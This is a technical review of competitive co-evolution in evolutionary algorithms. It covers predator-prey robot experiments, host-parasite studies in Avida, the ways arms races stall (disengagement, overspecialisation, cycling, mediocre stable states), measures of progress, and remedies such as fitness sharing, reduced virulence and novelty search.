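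The robots cycled among a few strategies. Predators either chased the prey or waited for it to come close. Prey either stayed still near a wall or kept moving fast. Chasing worked against prey that stayed still, because the prey often failed to detect the approach. Moving fast defeated the chasers, which were only half as quick. Waiting worked against fast prey, which tended to run into the predator. Staying still defeated predators that waited. In the best run, the prey adopted fast movement in generation 21, abandoned it 15 generations later, and returned to it in generations 58 and 98.

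Nolfi and Floreano then varied the set-up to see what would break the cycle.

| Change to the basic set-up | Result over 100 generations |
|---|---|
| Opponents drawn from all earlier generations | Both sides improved |
| A camera with a 240-degree view for the prey | Both sides improved, with the prey ahead |
| Five different arenas, some with obstacles | Slight average improvement for about 20 generations, and more in some runs |
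| Lamps and light sensors instead of cameras, with 13 obstacles | Clear average improvement |

The camera probably helped because it let prey refine the strategy they already had. Prey that can't see a predator coming can do little to improve their escape, so their best response to a good predator is to switch strategy. Evolving robots against an archive of earlier opponents helped less reliably. Once the prey had cameras, robots that had evolved against recent opponents tended to beat those that had evolved against the whole archive, though results varied a lot between runs.

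To find out what co-evolution adds, Nolfi and Floreano also took the best prey from their experiments, stopped them from evolving, and evolved new predators against them from scratch. In the set-ups with cameras, the new predators became almost perfect. In the arena with lamps and obstacles, eight of the ten runs failed, and even their best predators caught the prey less than 15 percent of the time. Predators that had evolved alongside the prey caught the best prey at least 25 percent of the time in nine runs out of ten. The new predators failed because the first random ones almost never caught such skilled prey, so nearly all of them scored zero and selection had no differences to act on. Co-evolution avoids this problem because the rivals start out unskilled and improve gradually.

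New prey, however, learned to escape the best predators in every set-up, including the one with lamps. So a specialist evolved against a single champion could usually beat it, even if the champion came from a population that had improved for many generations. Nolfi and Floreano concluded that some contests may have no strategy that works well against every opponent. If so, neither side can do better than switch to whatever beats its current opponent, and cycling is not a failure of the algorithm.

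### Progress over 150,000 generations

Two decades later, Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, got predator and prey robots to keep improving for far longer. They traced the cycling to "opportunistic" changes, which help a robot against its current opponents but make it worse against others. Ordinary selection keeps these changes, so they added a step to remove them.

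The two populations, each with 80 robots, took turns evolving. In each turn, ten robots from one population evolved for 100 generations against ten opponents from the other. The ten evolved robots and the original 80 then faced all 80 opponents, including the 70 that had taken no part in the training, and the best 80 of these 90 robots formed the new population. A robot that had merely found a trick against its ten training opponents was likely to be eliminated. The training opponents came from ten groups that were vulnerable to different robots, and success against strong opponents counted for more.

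Simione and Nolfi compared this method with a plain version, in which all the robots evolved against all the opponents and none were held back for testing. They ran each version five times for 150,000 generations. The robots were more sophisticated than those of 1998, with all-round cameras, ten internal units that could retain information from one moment to the next, and 442 evolved numbers. The predator was only 15 percent slower than the prey, and the scores depended on how long the prey survived. The plain version used the same robots but made no progress after the first 10,000 generations, so better robots can't explain the result.

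With the new method, the final predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, but only about 0.25 against the final prey. The final prey scored about 0.9 against predators from generation 10,000 and 0.75 against the final predators. Contests between contemporaries showed little of this improvement.

Robots that beat old opponents may only have adapted to their own past, so Simione and Nolfi also tested robots against opponents from later generations, which they had never met. Predators showed statistically significant progress up to generation 80,000, and prey up to generation 120,000. Simione and Nolfi describe this as global progress, meaning progress against opponents in general, over more than 100,000 generations. That holds for the prey, but the test detected no further gain by the predators after generation 80,000. Five runs may be too few to detect small gains. The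 final robots also did better against opponents from the plain version than against opponents from their own version.

A simpler method kept the final test against held-back opponents but dropped the varied groups and the extra weight for strong opponents. It also produced lasting progress, though its robots were somewhat weaker, so the test seems to have been the essential change. Adding an obstacle to the arena made no clear difference to the rate of progress, although richer arenas had helped some of the robots in 1998.

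Simione and Nolfi also measured how complex the robots' behaviour was:

c = Σ(|vₜ − vₜ₋₁| + |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|) / 2s

where v is the forward speed that the controller requests, r the turning speed, and s the number of time steps. A robot that circles steadily scores close to zero, and one that keeps reversing to block its opponent scores higher. This is a crude measure, since useless twitching would also raise it. Across generations, complexity rose closely with performance, with a correlation of 0.90 for predators and 0.95 for prey. But the two did not always rise together. Complexity stopped increasing at around generation 90,000, while the prey went on improving until generation 120,000. Some improvements made behaviour simpler or left its complexity unchanged.

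### Harder functions without simple escalation

Experiments in Avida, another simulated world of self-copying programs, give a clearer comparison because researchers can repeat them many times. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) evolved 50 populations of hosts with parasites and 50 without. A host got the resources it needed to reproduce by performing any of nine logic functions. A parasite could infect a host only if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80 percent of the host's processor time.

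Avida supplied only one logic operation, NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Hosts had to build everything else from it. NOT takes one NAND operation, AND two, and OR three. The hardest of the nine functions, EQU, tests whether two inputs are equal. It takes five NAND operations, and the shortest program for it has nearly 20 instructions that must work together precisely. Hosts began with only NOT and gained no extra resources for harder functions.

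EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of those without. In an earlier Avida experiment without parasites, which gave larger rewards for harder functions, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Parasites thus had much of the effect of hand-designed rewards, though the two experiments were not identical. When Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up with simpler functions than hosts that kept their parasites, but more complex functions than hosts that had never had any.

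Zaman and colleagues did not consider an arms race a sufficient explanation, though it seems the obvious one. A harder function protects a host only against parasites that can't perform that function, not against every parasite with easier functions. The hosts' first new function was usually NAND, which is no more complex than NOT, so hosts and parasites could have kept switching between the two indefinitely.

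Hosts did not go back to old functions, because the parasites had kept theirs. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one. A host that returned to an old function was therefore likely to meet parasites that could still exploit it, and the unused functions that remained were mostly harder ones. Zaman and colleagues tested this by removing the variety. They selected a single host that resisted the current parasite, then a single parasite that could infect that host, and continued for 50 rounds. The hosts ended up no more complex than those that had evolved without parasites, so repeated defence and counter-defence did not by itself build complexity.

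Two further experiments test whether a rival has to respond or only has to be difficult and varied, a question Hillis left open. In one, Zaman and colleagues fixed the mix of parasites as it was halfway through an earlier run. In the other, they replayed the parasite changes from an earlier run, so the parasites changed but did not react to the current hosts. Hosts became more complex with either kind of parasite than with none, but they became most complex with parasites that could respond. The replayed parasites died out in 30 runs, compared with 12 for evolving parasites, so part of the difference may come from hosts that escaped their parasites altogether.

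Parasites also made it easier for hosts to adapt. Mutations that swapped one function for another in a single step were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. The difference was smaller but still present when Zaman and colleagues compared hosts that performed identical functions. But parasites could raise complexity only so far. Hosts that started with EQU at first switched to simpler functions, which let them escape infection, and their average complexity levelled off at about the same point as in populations that started with NOT.

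### Prey that learn to look

Predators had a similar effect in an Avida world where programs moved around a grid and ate food. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) compared 30 trials in which predators could evolve with 30 in which they could not. Each trial lasted about 19,500 generations of prey. A predator was any program that had acquired an instruction for attacking others and used it successfully. All programs could evolve to use sensors that reached up to ten cells ahead, but the sensors helped only programs that acted on what they detected.

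Wagner and colleagues defined behavioural intelligence as the share of a program's executed instructions that used information from its sensors. It averaged 0.094 in prey that had evolved with predators and 0.050 in prey that had evolved without them. Obstacles in the landscape had no detectable effect.

The prey improved by trying many combinations of moving and turning, which Wagner and colleagues call a strategy chase, rather than simply by becoming faster or more complex. In 27 of the 30 trials with predators, the prey eventually settled on a high-movement style that prey without predators never discovered. But they moved less than they had at their peak, and their movement did not keep increasing in response to predators. For long periods, they became harder to catch while making hardly any more use of their sensors.

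To check whether the prey were improving, Wagner and colleagues took predators from the middle of each trial and released them among prey from different times. The rate of successful attacks was about a third lower against the final prey than against the earliest. Later predators were also better than earlier ones at catching prey from the middle of the trial. Wagner and colleagues reserve the term "arms race" for traits that become steadily more extreme or complex, but these populations were in an arms race if the term only requires both sides to become more capable.

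Evolving with predators also made prey better at competing with other prey. Wagner and colleagues put prey that had evolved with predators and prey that had not together in new worlds with food but no predators. Each population that had evolved with predators met 30 that had not, and its descendants typically made up the majority at the end of 23 or 24 of those contests, even though the losers had evolved in a world without predators. When Wagner and colleagues made the prey unable to see food, the reproductive success of those that had evolved with predators fell by about 10 percent, while the others were hardly affected. Prey that had evolved to look out for predators had apparently adapted the same skills to finding food.

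This is some of the best evidence that competition can build ability, because the winners had to use their skills where there was no predator. The sorting networks and the logic functions also show gains that do not depend on the rival's current strength. But the robots of 1998 had rivals too, and in the basic set-up they only cycled through strategies. Competition built lasting ability when old tricks stopped working, either because parasites could still exploit them or because robots were selected by testing them against opponents they had not trained on. The learners also had to be able to improve, and the prey without cameras hardly could. All of these programs were tiny, most with at most a few hundred evolved numbers or instructions, so they show that competition can produce new skills but not how far it can take a much larger system.

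## Why do arms races stall, and how can progress be told from going in circles?

Arms races stall because selection responds only to results against current opponents, and those results can improve without any gain in ability. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) sorts the failures into four kinds: disengagement, overspecialisation, cycling and mediocre stable states. These failures have different causes, but several are easy to mistake for healthy competition from the scores alone.

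### Disengagement

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, designed three games that make the causes easier to see. Each player is a number or a list of numbers, and higher numbers are better. Selection depends only on which opponents a player beats, but researchers can check the numbers to see whether the winners really are better.

In the simplest game, each player is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. *Co-evolutionary Design II*, a lecture by Noble on these experiments, describes runs with two populations of 25. Both populations climbed to the maximum when each player met 15 opponents, but they periodically disengaged when each met only one.

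Suppose one population has numbers from 40 to 45 and the other has numbers from 50 to 55. The second population wins every contest, so all members of the same population score equally. Selection stops, mutations build up whether they help or not, and the populations drift until their ranges happen to overlap again. Larger samples of opponents make such a gap less likely to open. While the ranges overlap, a player of 44 will usually beat more of its 15 opponents than a player of 41 will, but the result of a single contest depends heavily on which opponent the player faces.

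Cartlidge explains how a lopsided contest can become more lopsided. If parasites beat nearly all hosts, the only useful tests are the few parasites that some hosts can still beat. But those parasites have the lowest scores in their population, so they leave few offspring and the useful tests disappear. The risk is greatest when one side has the easier task, as evaders often do early in a contest with pursuers, and smaller when scores record the margin of victory. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, evolved simulated creatures with such scores and never saw selection stop, because even creatures with no chance of winning differed in how badly they lost.

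One side's success can also cause disengagement. If a poker player learns to hide every clue about their hand, opponents have no signals to read, and their skill at reading them decays. Cartlidge calls this asymmetrical disengagement because selection still acts on the poker player, who would lose by giving signals again.

### Overspecialisation

In another of Watson and Pollack's games, each player has ten numbers, and the winner is the player who scores higher on the number where the two differ most. A specialist with 9 on one number and 3 on the other nine beats an all-rounder with 5 on all ten, because they differ by 4 on the specialist's best number and by only 2 on the rest. The specialist wins even though its numbers total 36 and the all-rounder's total 50.

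Once every player has a 9 on the first number, that number gives no one an advantage, and players gain by raising a different one. They can gain even if the first number falls. A player with 6 on the first number, 7 on the second and 3 on the rest beats the original specialist, because it leads by 4 on the second number and trails by only 3 on the first. In the runs Noble describes, the populations specialised in a few numbers at a time and no true generalist evolved.

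Cartlidge gives the example of tennis players who discover that their opponents react slowly. Hitting the ball harder wins points, so the players develop power at the expense of agility, accuracy and stamina, until they are helpless against a good all-rounder. Miconi saw something similar among the simulated creatures, where crude opponents that exploited one weakness often displaced more sophisticated and promising ones.

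### Cycling

Watson and Pollack's remaining game reverses the rule, so that the number on which two players differ least decides the contest. This makes the game intransitive, for example among the players a = (1, 6), b = (4, 5) and c = (2, 4).

- a and b differ by 3 on the first number and 1 on the second. The second decides, and a wins by 6 to 5.
- b and c differ by 2 on the first number and 1 on the second. The second decides, and b wins by 5 to 4.
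- c and a differ by 1 on the first number and 2 on the second. The first decides, and c wins by 2 to 1.

A population of b can therefore change to a, then to c, then back to b, with every newcomer winning. The totals along the way are 9, 7, 6 and 9.

Noble reports that in the runs with ten numbers, this rule could even push the numbers down, and that random drift was not the cause. A two-number example shows how this can happen. The first player is (20, 20), and any newcomer that beats the current player replaces it. A newcomer of (21, 17) wins on the first number, and (18, 18) then beats (21, 17) on the second. Two more replacements of the same kind lead to (16, 16).

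| Player | Against (20, 20) | Against (21, 17) | Against (18, 18) | Against (19, 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (21, 17) | Wins | | | |
| (18, 18) | Loses | Wins | | |
| (19, 15) | Loses | Loses | Wins | |
| (16, 16) | Loses | Loses | Loses | Wins |

Each newcomer beats the player it replaces and loses to all the earlier ones.

Such a decline is possible in an intransitive game but not inevitable. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, analyse the game with two numbers and no upper limit. They use the simplest possible learner, a single player that is replaced by a random mutant whenever the mutant wins. Half of the winning mutants are higher on both numbers, and the other half gain on one number but lose more on the other, like the players in the table. Even so, if a mutation can move a player by at most 1, each number rises by an average of about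 0.12 per winning step. After 100 such steps, each number is up by about 12, give or take 5. The gain grows in proportion to the number of steps n, but the random scatter only with √n, so later players almost always beat much earlier ones.

Funes and Pujals prove that the outcome depends on the average of all winning steps. If these steps cancel out exactly, the player wanders at random, and larger populations don't help. In a game they call deceiving, the average winning step leads to positions that lose to the starting point. The player wins every contest on the way but becomes ever more likely to lose to its own ancestors. Choosing the best of many mutants helps in that game.

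Watson and Pollack's players may have done worse than this analysis suggests because they had ten numbers. The smallest of the ten differences decided each contest, so the result gave little information about the other nine. The numbers also had an upper limit. Funes and Pujals show that with such a limit, their own learner never settles at the best position, even if one exists. Near the limit there is little room to raise both numbers, so most of the remaining ways to win involve lowering one.

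Cycling can occur without an intransitive game. Cartlidge also mentions repeated arms races and crashes, which Dawkins and Krebs described for body size. Predators evolve to be large enough to swallow their prey, while prey evolve to be too large to swallow. Larger size also has disadvantages, and eventually these outweigh the benefit for one side. Selection then favours a rapid reduction in that side's size, and the race may later start again.

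### Mediocre stable states

In a mediocre stable state, the players stop improving although much better play is possible. Cartlidge imagines two populations of chess players who alternate between white and black. If everyone deliberately loses with black, everyone wins half their games, as they would if they all played brilliantly. A player who could also win with black would do better, so this state lasts only while no small mutation produces such a player.

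A coin game gives a firmer example. Generators produce heads or tails, and predictors try to guess which. The best predictor guesses at random. But the population can instead split in two, with half the predictors always guessing heads and half always guessing tails. A generator that produces heads with probability p then faces correct guesses at the rate

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

whatever p is, so no generator gains by changing. If the generators are unbiased, no predictor gains either. The scores are the same as they would be with ideal players, yet anyone who knew which kind of predictor they faced could beat it every time.

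Whether such a state is a failure depends on who is judging. Cartlidge compares it to the Western Front in the First World War, where troops on both sides fired their artillery at the same time each day and avoided firing at mealtimes. This suited the soldiers but not their officers, who ended it by rotating the troops and ordering raids.

### When exploiting a rival helps and when it narrows

Exploiting an opponent's weaknesses can improve strategies but also make them less general. Pagie and Mitchell found signs of both in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*. They evolved rules for a ring of 149 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step, a rule sets every cell's new value from its current value and those of the three cells on either side. Within 320 steps, the whole ring should turn to 1 if it started with more 1s than 0s, and to 0 otherwise. This is hard because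 each new value is based on only seven cells.

Rules that always give the same answer are right about half the time. Block-expanding rules are right in 55 to 72 percent of cases. They give one answer unless the ring contains a long enough run of the other digit, which then spreads around it. The best rules, called particle rules, rely on interactions between larger patterns and are right in 72 percent of cases or more. The best rule known when Pagie and Mitchell wrote reached 86 percent.

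Earlier attempts to co-evolve the rules with the starting strings often cycled. The strings alternated between mostly 0s and mostly 1s, while the rules alternated between always answering 0 and always answering 1. Pagie and Mitchell used a method that had avoided this. It placed 900 rules and 900 strings on a grid and tested rules only on neighbouring strings. A string scored zero if the local rule classified it correctly. If the rule got it wrong, the string scored more the clearer its majority was, which favoured strings that were misleading but not too evenly split to classify. For comparison, Pagie and Mitchell also evolved rules against random strings. They ran each version 100 times, for 5,000 generations per run.

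| How the strings arose | Runs that found particle rules | Average of the best particle rule in each such run |
|---|---|---|
| Strings evolved | 86 of 100 | 76 percent |
| Only the share of 1s evolved, in random order | 23 of 100 | 80 percent |
| Random strings every generation | 2 of 100 | Not given |

The strings evolved in ways that made the block-expanding rules fail. A string of mostly 0s, for example, acquired a block of 1s just long enough to spread and produce the wrong answer. Rules that depended on such blocks lost their advantage, which led the population towards particle rules. When Pagie and Mitchell let only the share of 1s evolve and put the digits in random order, such blocks could no longer evolve, and far fewer evolutionary runs succeeded. These runs still did better than those with random strings, perhaps because the difficulty of the strings adjusted to the ability of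 the rules.

The particle rules that evolved without the traps were more accurate on ordinary strings, scoring 80 percent against 76 percent for those from the full version. Pagie and Mitchell suggest that rules in the full version adapted to their opponents' particular traps, while random arrangements gave a more typical sample of the task. In one run of the full version that they examined closely, five rules from the last generation did better on strings from the block-expanding period than on random strings with the same shares of 1s, so the old traps now helped the rules classify correctly. But the same rules did worse on strings from the later period, which had evolved to exploit particle rules.

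Exploitation may not explain the whole four-point gap, because the averages include only the runs that found particle rules, and the 23 runs that did so without traps may have been unusually good. The effect on whether runs find particle rules at all is much larger and does not have this problem.

### What a win rate can hide

A flat win rate can hide improvement or decline. Two chess programs that improve at the same pace will show a flat win rate, and so will two players in the simplest number game who both fall from 90 to 10, each winning half the contests throughout. A rising win rate is also ambiguous, because one side may have improved, the other may have declined, or both may have declined at different speeds. The players in the table above got worse even though each won every contest against the player it replaced. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) call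 graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless".

School exams have the same problem. Cartlidge notes that by 2003, pass rates in A-levels, which students in England and Wales take at about 18, had risen for 21 years in a row. Because exams change along with teaching, the pass rate alone could not show whether students were improving or exams were getting easier. Cartlidge suggests giving a small sample of students the same secret exam every year.

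Miconi argues that much of the confusion comes from using one word, progress, for three different things. In each case the question is whether newer players do better than their ancestors, but the opponents used for the comparison differ:

- Local progress is improvement against current opponents.
- Historical progress is improvement against all the opponents that have appeared so far.
- Global progress is improvement against all possible opponents.

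The player (16, 16) in the table made local progress, because it beats its current opponent, (19, 15). But it made no historical progress, since it wins only once against the first four players, while (20, 20) wins twice and draws with itself.

Selection directly produces only local progress. An archive can turn this into historical progress, because players then have to keep beating old opponents. Neither kind of progress guarantees global progress. Miconi's main evidence comes from Nolfi and Floreano, whose archive-trained robots sometimes lost to robots that had evolved without an archive.

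Most researchers want global progress, but nobody can measure it unless the set of opponents is small enough to test completely. It also depends on how much weight each opponent gets. Most possible robot controllers can probably barely steer, so a robot could have a high average score against all of them and still lose to every competent rival.

### Tests against earlier and later opponents

In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed the CIAO plot (current individuals against ancestral opponents) as a way to look for historical progress. After a run, the best player of each generation plays the best opponent from its own generation and every earlier one, and a grid shows the results as shades of grey. If players improve steadily, they win by more against older opponents, so the grid should show a smooth gradient. Regular cycling should produce diagonal stripes, because players beat opponents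 of some ages and lose to opponents of other ages.

Real plots are rarely so clear. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 plots in the literature. Eight showed a smooth gradient, four showed no progress, and none had regular stripes. The other ten had a "tartan" pattern, a patchwork of lines and rectangles. A rectangle appears when neither side's best player changes its strategy for a while.

To find out what the tartan pattern means, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of 20 players at rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to play each move equally often. With a simple encoding of the players, the populations went through a full cycle about every 40 generations, and the plot had diagonal stripes that became obvious only after image processing. Irregular cycling and random drift both produced tartan, so a tartan plot alone is weak evidence of cycling. Nolfi and Floreano interpreted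 such plots as support for cycling in their robots, but they also had better evidence, because they had seen the robots return to old strategies.

A master tournament matches the best player of every generation against the best opponents of all generations, including later ones. It can therefore show whether a player copes with opponents it never met, which a CIAO plot cannot do. It takes about twice as many pairings, or 10,000 rather than 5,050 for one population over 100 generations. Over 150,000 generations, a full tournament would take 22.5 billion pairings, so researchers have to test a sample.

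Even a complete master tournament uses opponents from a single run. If two populations of tennis players spend the whole run learning to hit harder, each generation will beat the previous ones and the results will look like perfect progress. A patient all-rounder might be able to beat them all, but the tournament can't show this because neither population contains one. Miconi proposes cross-validation between separate runs, which helps if the runs have developed in different directions, but separate runs can also miss the same strategies.

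A dominance tournament, which Stanley and Miikkulainen proposed in 2002, filters out noisy ups and downs by keeping only the players that beat every earlier dominant player. Of the five players in the table, it keeps (20, 20) because it came first and (21, 17) because it beats (20, 20), but it keeps none of the later three. The method gives no further information about those three, and Cartlidge warns that it discards so much information that researchers should use it only alongside CIAO plots.

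Fixed benchmarks avoid the problem of changing opponents. Researchers who co-evolved backgammon players in the 1990s, for instance, tested them against a standard program called PUBEVAL. But a benchmark can disengage too, because it cannot separate better players from worse ones if every player beats it or none can. Cartlidge adds that designing a good set of tests may be as hard as solving the original problem.

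### What the search is looking for

All these tests rely on a clear definition of "better". Ficici argued that a co-evolutionary search needs a solution concept, which is a definition of what counts as a solution. This need is easy to overlook because in ordinary optimisation the score provides the definition. In a contest, the same results can give different winners depending on the definition used.

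The most demanding definition requires a player that beats every rival. No such player exists among a, b and c, so a search for one would go in circles forever. Another definition requires an equilibrium mixture, which does exist here. It is a player that chooses a, b or c at random, each a third of the time. Against a, it wins when it plays c, loses when it plays b and draws when it plays a. The same balance holds against b and c, so none of them beats it on average. If a player of (7, 7) then appears, it beats all three, and both definitions select it alone. The two definitions give different answers only when no player beats every rival, which Miconi thinks is usual in even moderately complex problems.

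Many researchers implicitly use a third definition, the player with the highest average score, who can still lose a few games. Suppose one player beats everyone except a single specialist, who beats nobody else. The player is not a solution if a solution has to beat every rival, but its average score is excellent.

A search that picks the player with the best average result can go backwards even if it remembers everything. Suppose that player X can beat opponents 1, 4 and 5, and player Y can beat 2 and 3. When the search has found only opponent 1, X has the better average. After it finds opponents 2 and 3, Y leads by two wins to one. After it finds 4 and 5, X leads again by three to two. The search has dropped the better player and then returned to it, although each choice was correct on the evidence so far. Ficici proved that defining the best player by average result does not guarantee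 steady improvement, whereas the equilibrium definition does.

An equilibrium mixture avoids this reversal because if a new player beats it on average, that mixture can never again be an equilibrium as long as the search keeps the player in memory. The search may have to change its answer many times, but it never returns to one it has rejected. The current mixture may still lose to opponents it has not been tested against.

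The choice of definition also changes what counts as a failure. In the coin game, predictors that always guess heads or always guess tails are poor players individually. But if a researcher treats the whole population as one player and picks a predictor at random for each toss, the population plays an equilibrium mixture, so the state is mediocre only if the aim was to produce a single good predictor.

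Another definition, Pareto dominance, rejects a player only if some other player does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Ficici proved that it can also guarantee steady improvement under certain conditions. But it often rejects few players. Miconi cites experiments by Ficici and Pollack in which more than 75 percent of all the players explored survived.

Equilibrium mixtures also have practical drawbacks. The guarantee holds only if the search keeps every opponent and tests new players against all of them, which soon takes a lot of computation. The mixture may need many strategies, and it does little to exploit weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium mixture only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every time.

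## Which methods keep co-evolving populations improving?

Several methods keep co-evolving populations improving for longer, but each prevents only some failures, and fixing one can make another worse. Most methods change either which opponents a player meets or how much reward it gets for beating them.

### Fitness sharing, shared sampling and the hall of fame

In the mid-1990s Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced three methods that later researchers often combined. One of them, competitive fitness sharing, protects players with rare abilities. Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, give the rule as

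fᵢ = Σ 1/Nⱼ

where the sum covers every opponent j that player i beats, and Nⱼ is the number of times that opponent lost. Suppose A, B and C all beat opponents 1 and 2, while D beats only opponent 3. If fitness is the number of wins, D comes last. With sharing, A, B and C each earn 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.67, and D earns 1. D therefore leaves more offspring, and the ability to beat opponent 3 survives. If a second D then replaces C, each D earns only 1/2, while A and B earn 1 each, so the reward for a rare ability falls as the ability spreads.

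Shared sampling reduces the number of contests needed by choosing a small but varied set of opponents. The algorithm starts with the opponent that won most often in the previous generation, then keeps adding opponents that did well against the players those already chosen failed to beat. If parasite P beats hosts 1 to 6, Q beats hosts 1 to 5 and R beats hosts 7 and 8, a sample of two consists of P and R, although Q won more often than R.

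The hall of fame is an archive of the best player from every generation. Players compete against a random selection from it as well as current opponents, so they lose fitness if they forget how to beat old rivals. *Co-evolving Real-Time Strategy Game Micro* (2018), which applies all three methods to small battles in a strategy game, presents the hall of fame as protection against cycling in intransitive contests. In the robot duels of *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011), eight of each network's 12 opponents came from a hall of fame. Recent work with language models uses similar archives, such as collections of past Core War programs and memory banks of questions.

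Lubberts and Miikkulainen tested what each method contributes by evolving neural networks to play Go on a small board and switching the methods off one at a time. They counted how many generations the networks took to beat GNU Go, an existing program.

| Methods in use | Average generations to beat GNU Go |
|---|---|
| All three | 7 |
| No hall of fame | 12 |
| No shared sampling | 20 |
| No fitness sharing | 29 |

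All three methods helped, but GNU Go played badly on such a small board, and people could still beat the networks fairly easily. The runs were also too short to test the hall of fame well, since it matters most when a population has had time to forget. In a second comparison, networks did better when their opponents also improved. Networks that evolved against GNU Go first beat it in generation 18 and then stopped improving. In a typical co-evolved run, the networks beat it after five generations and soon could beat every network that had trained against it.

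### Parasites that win less often

Fitness sharing can't help a population that loses every contest, because there are no wins to share. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, took a remedy for this kind of disengagement from biology. A cold spreads through contact between people, so it does better if they are well enough to go out. Co-evolutionary algorithms usually reward parasites for every win, but Cartlidge and Bullock gave the highest fitness to parasites whose hosts won a quarter of the time. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, give a later, adjustable version of the rule:

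f = 2x/v − x²/v²

Here x is the parasite's share of wins and v is its virulence, which the researcher sets between 0.5 and 1. The formula equals 1 − (1 − x/v)², so fitness is highest when x = v.

| Parasite's share of wins | Fitness at v = 1 | Fitness at v = 0.75 | Fitness at v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50 percent | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 75 percent | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
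| 100 percent | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

A parasite that always wins is a poor test because it gives every host the same score. A parasite that beats 15 of 20 hosts separates five better hosts from 15 worse ones, which distinguishes 5 × 15 = 75 pairs. One that beats ten distinguishes 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, the most possible.

Cartlidge and Bullock tested reduced virulence, which means parasites no longer earn the most by winning every contest. In their game, each host is a string of 100 digits, each 0 or 1, and the player with more 1s wins. They gave each parasite two strings and counted every position with a 1 in either, so random strings score about 50 for a host and 75 for a parasite. In a typical run with ordinary rewards, both sides improved quickly, disengaged at about generation 75 and drifted back to those scores. With reduced virulence, they stayed engaged and both reached higher scores. When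 each parasite had three strings, populations with ordinary rewards disengaged almost at once and never recovered, while every run with reduced virulence stayed engaged.

Reduced virulence also improved sorting networks, at least in small populations. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved networks of 45 comparisons to sort 13 numbers, and each parasite was a set of 40 lists. They ran each version 30 times and checked the best networks against every possible list of 0s and 1s. With populations of 25, reduced virulence produced clearly better networks for the same amount of computing. The advantage was smaller with populations of 50 and smaller still with 100. This would be expected if the method works by preventing disengagement, since a small population is more likely to fall behind its rivals as a whole. But Cartlidge and Bullock had no measure of disengagement for these runs, and they call the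 results suggestive, not conclusive. They also suspect that the limit on parasites kept hosts from reaching perfect scores in the string game.

The right virulence depends on how lopsided the contest is, which can change during a run. A later method, autonomous virulence adaptation, lowers virulence when a population's average score is above a target of 0.56 and raises it when the score is below.

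Substitution of the fittest does without such settings. Let δ be the gap between the two populations' average scores, which is 0 when they are level and 1 when one side wins everything. Whenever the gap widens, the algorithm calculates

κ = nδ^(1/δ)

where n is the size of each population. In the leading population, the κ worst players replace the κ best, and in the trailing population the κ best replace the κ worst. The algorithm also lowers the leaders' scores by δ and raises the others' by the same amount. At δ = 0.5, the formula gives a quarter of each population, but at δ = 0.25 it gives only about 0.4 percent. At δ = 1 it gives the whole population, so the substitution changes nothing. The method can therefore prevent disengagement but can't reverse it once it is complete.

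Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge compared the two automatic methods in a version of the string game, with 50 trials at each of many levels of bias. Substitution kept the populations engaged in every trial at 38 levels, and virulence adaptation did so at 12. Virulence adaptation was at some disadvantage because its settings came from shorter runs with a narrower range of biases. But longer engagement did not lead to better hosts in this game. Hosts found the perfect string about equally often with either method, and when the bias was very large they came closer to it with virulence adaptation.

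### Rewards for new behaviour

Two populations can stay engaged while using only a few strategies. Novelty search addresses this by rewarding players for behaving differently from others, whether or not they win. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen tested it on simulated predators and prey in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014). They described each robot's behaviour with four numbers: the length of the chase, the robot's speed, and its average distances from its opponent and from the nearest wall. A robot's novelty was how far its four numbers were, on average, from those of the most similar current and stored robots.

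With ordinary selection, 23 of 30 runs settled mainly on predators that drove at full speed until they detected the prey and then chased it. The robots' opponents came from a hall of fame, so memory of past opponents alone did not produce variety. Novelty search also found equally good predators that waited by a wall or backed away slowly before rushing at the prey.

Novelty search did not produce significantly better robots than ordinary selection. When Gomes and colleagues used novelty alone for both populations, the best prey escaped strong predators 37 percent of the time, versus 50 percent under ordinary selection. Selecting for novelty only among the better half of each population raised this to 48 percent and kept much of the variety. Novelty search is therefore most useful when the aim is a range of good strategies, as in a game where people would tire of a single computer opponent.

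### Pareto archives and tests on held-back opponents

A Pareto archive selects players by which opponents they can beat, regardless of when the players appeared. It drops a player only if another player Pareto-dominates it. Suppose X beats opponents 1 and 2, Y beats only opponent 3, and Z beats only opponent 1. The archive drops Z because X beats every opponent Z beats and one more. It keeps Y because no other player beats opponent 3. The archive thus protects against forgetting without storing every old champion.

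In 2001 Noble and Watson applied Pareto selection to poker, treating each opponent as a separate goal. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) reports that their players did better than those from an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, though not remarkably well. Later versions of the method limit the size of the archive they keep. De Jong's Layered Pareto Coevolutionary Archive also removes duplicates and is pruned over time. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge report that virulence adaptation evolved good sorting networks with much less computation than this archive needed.

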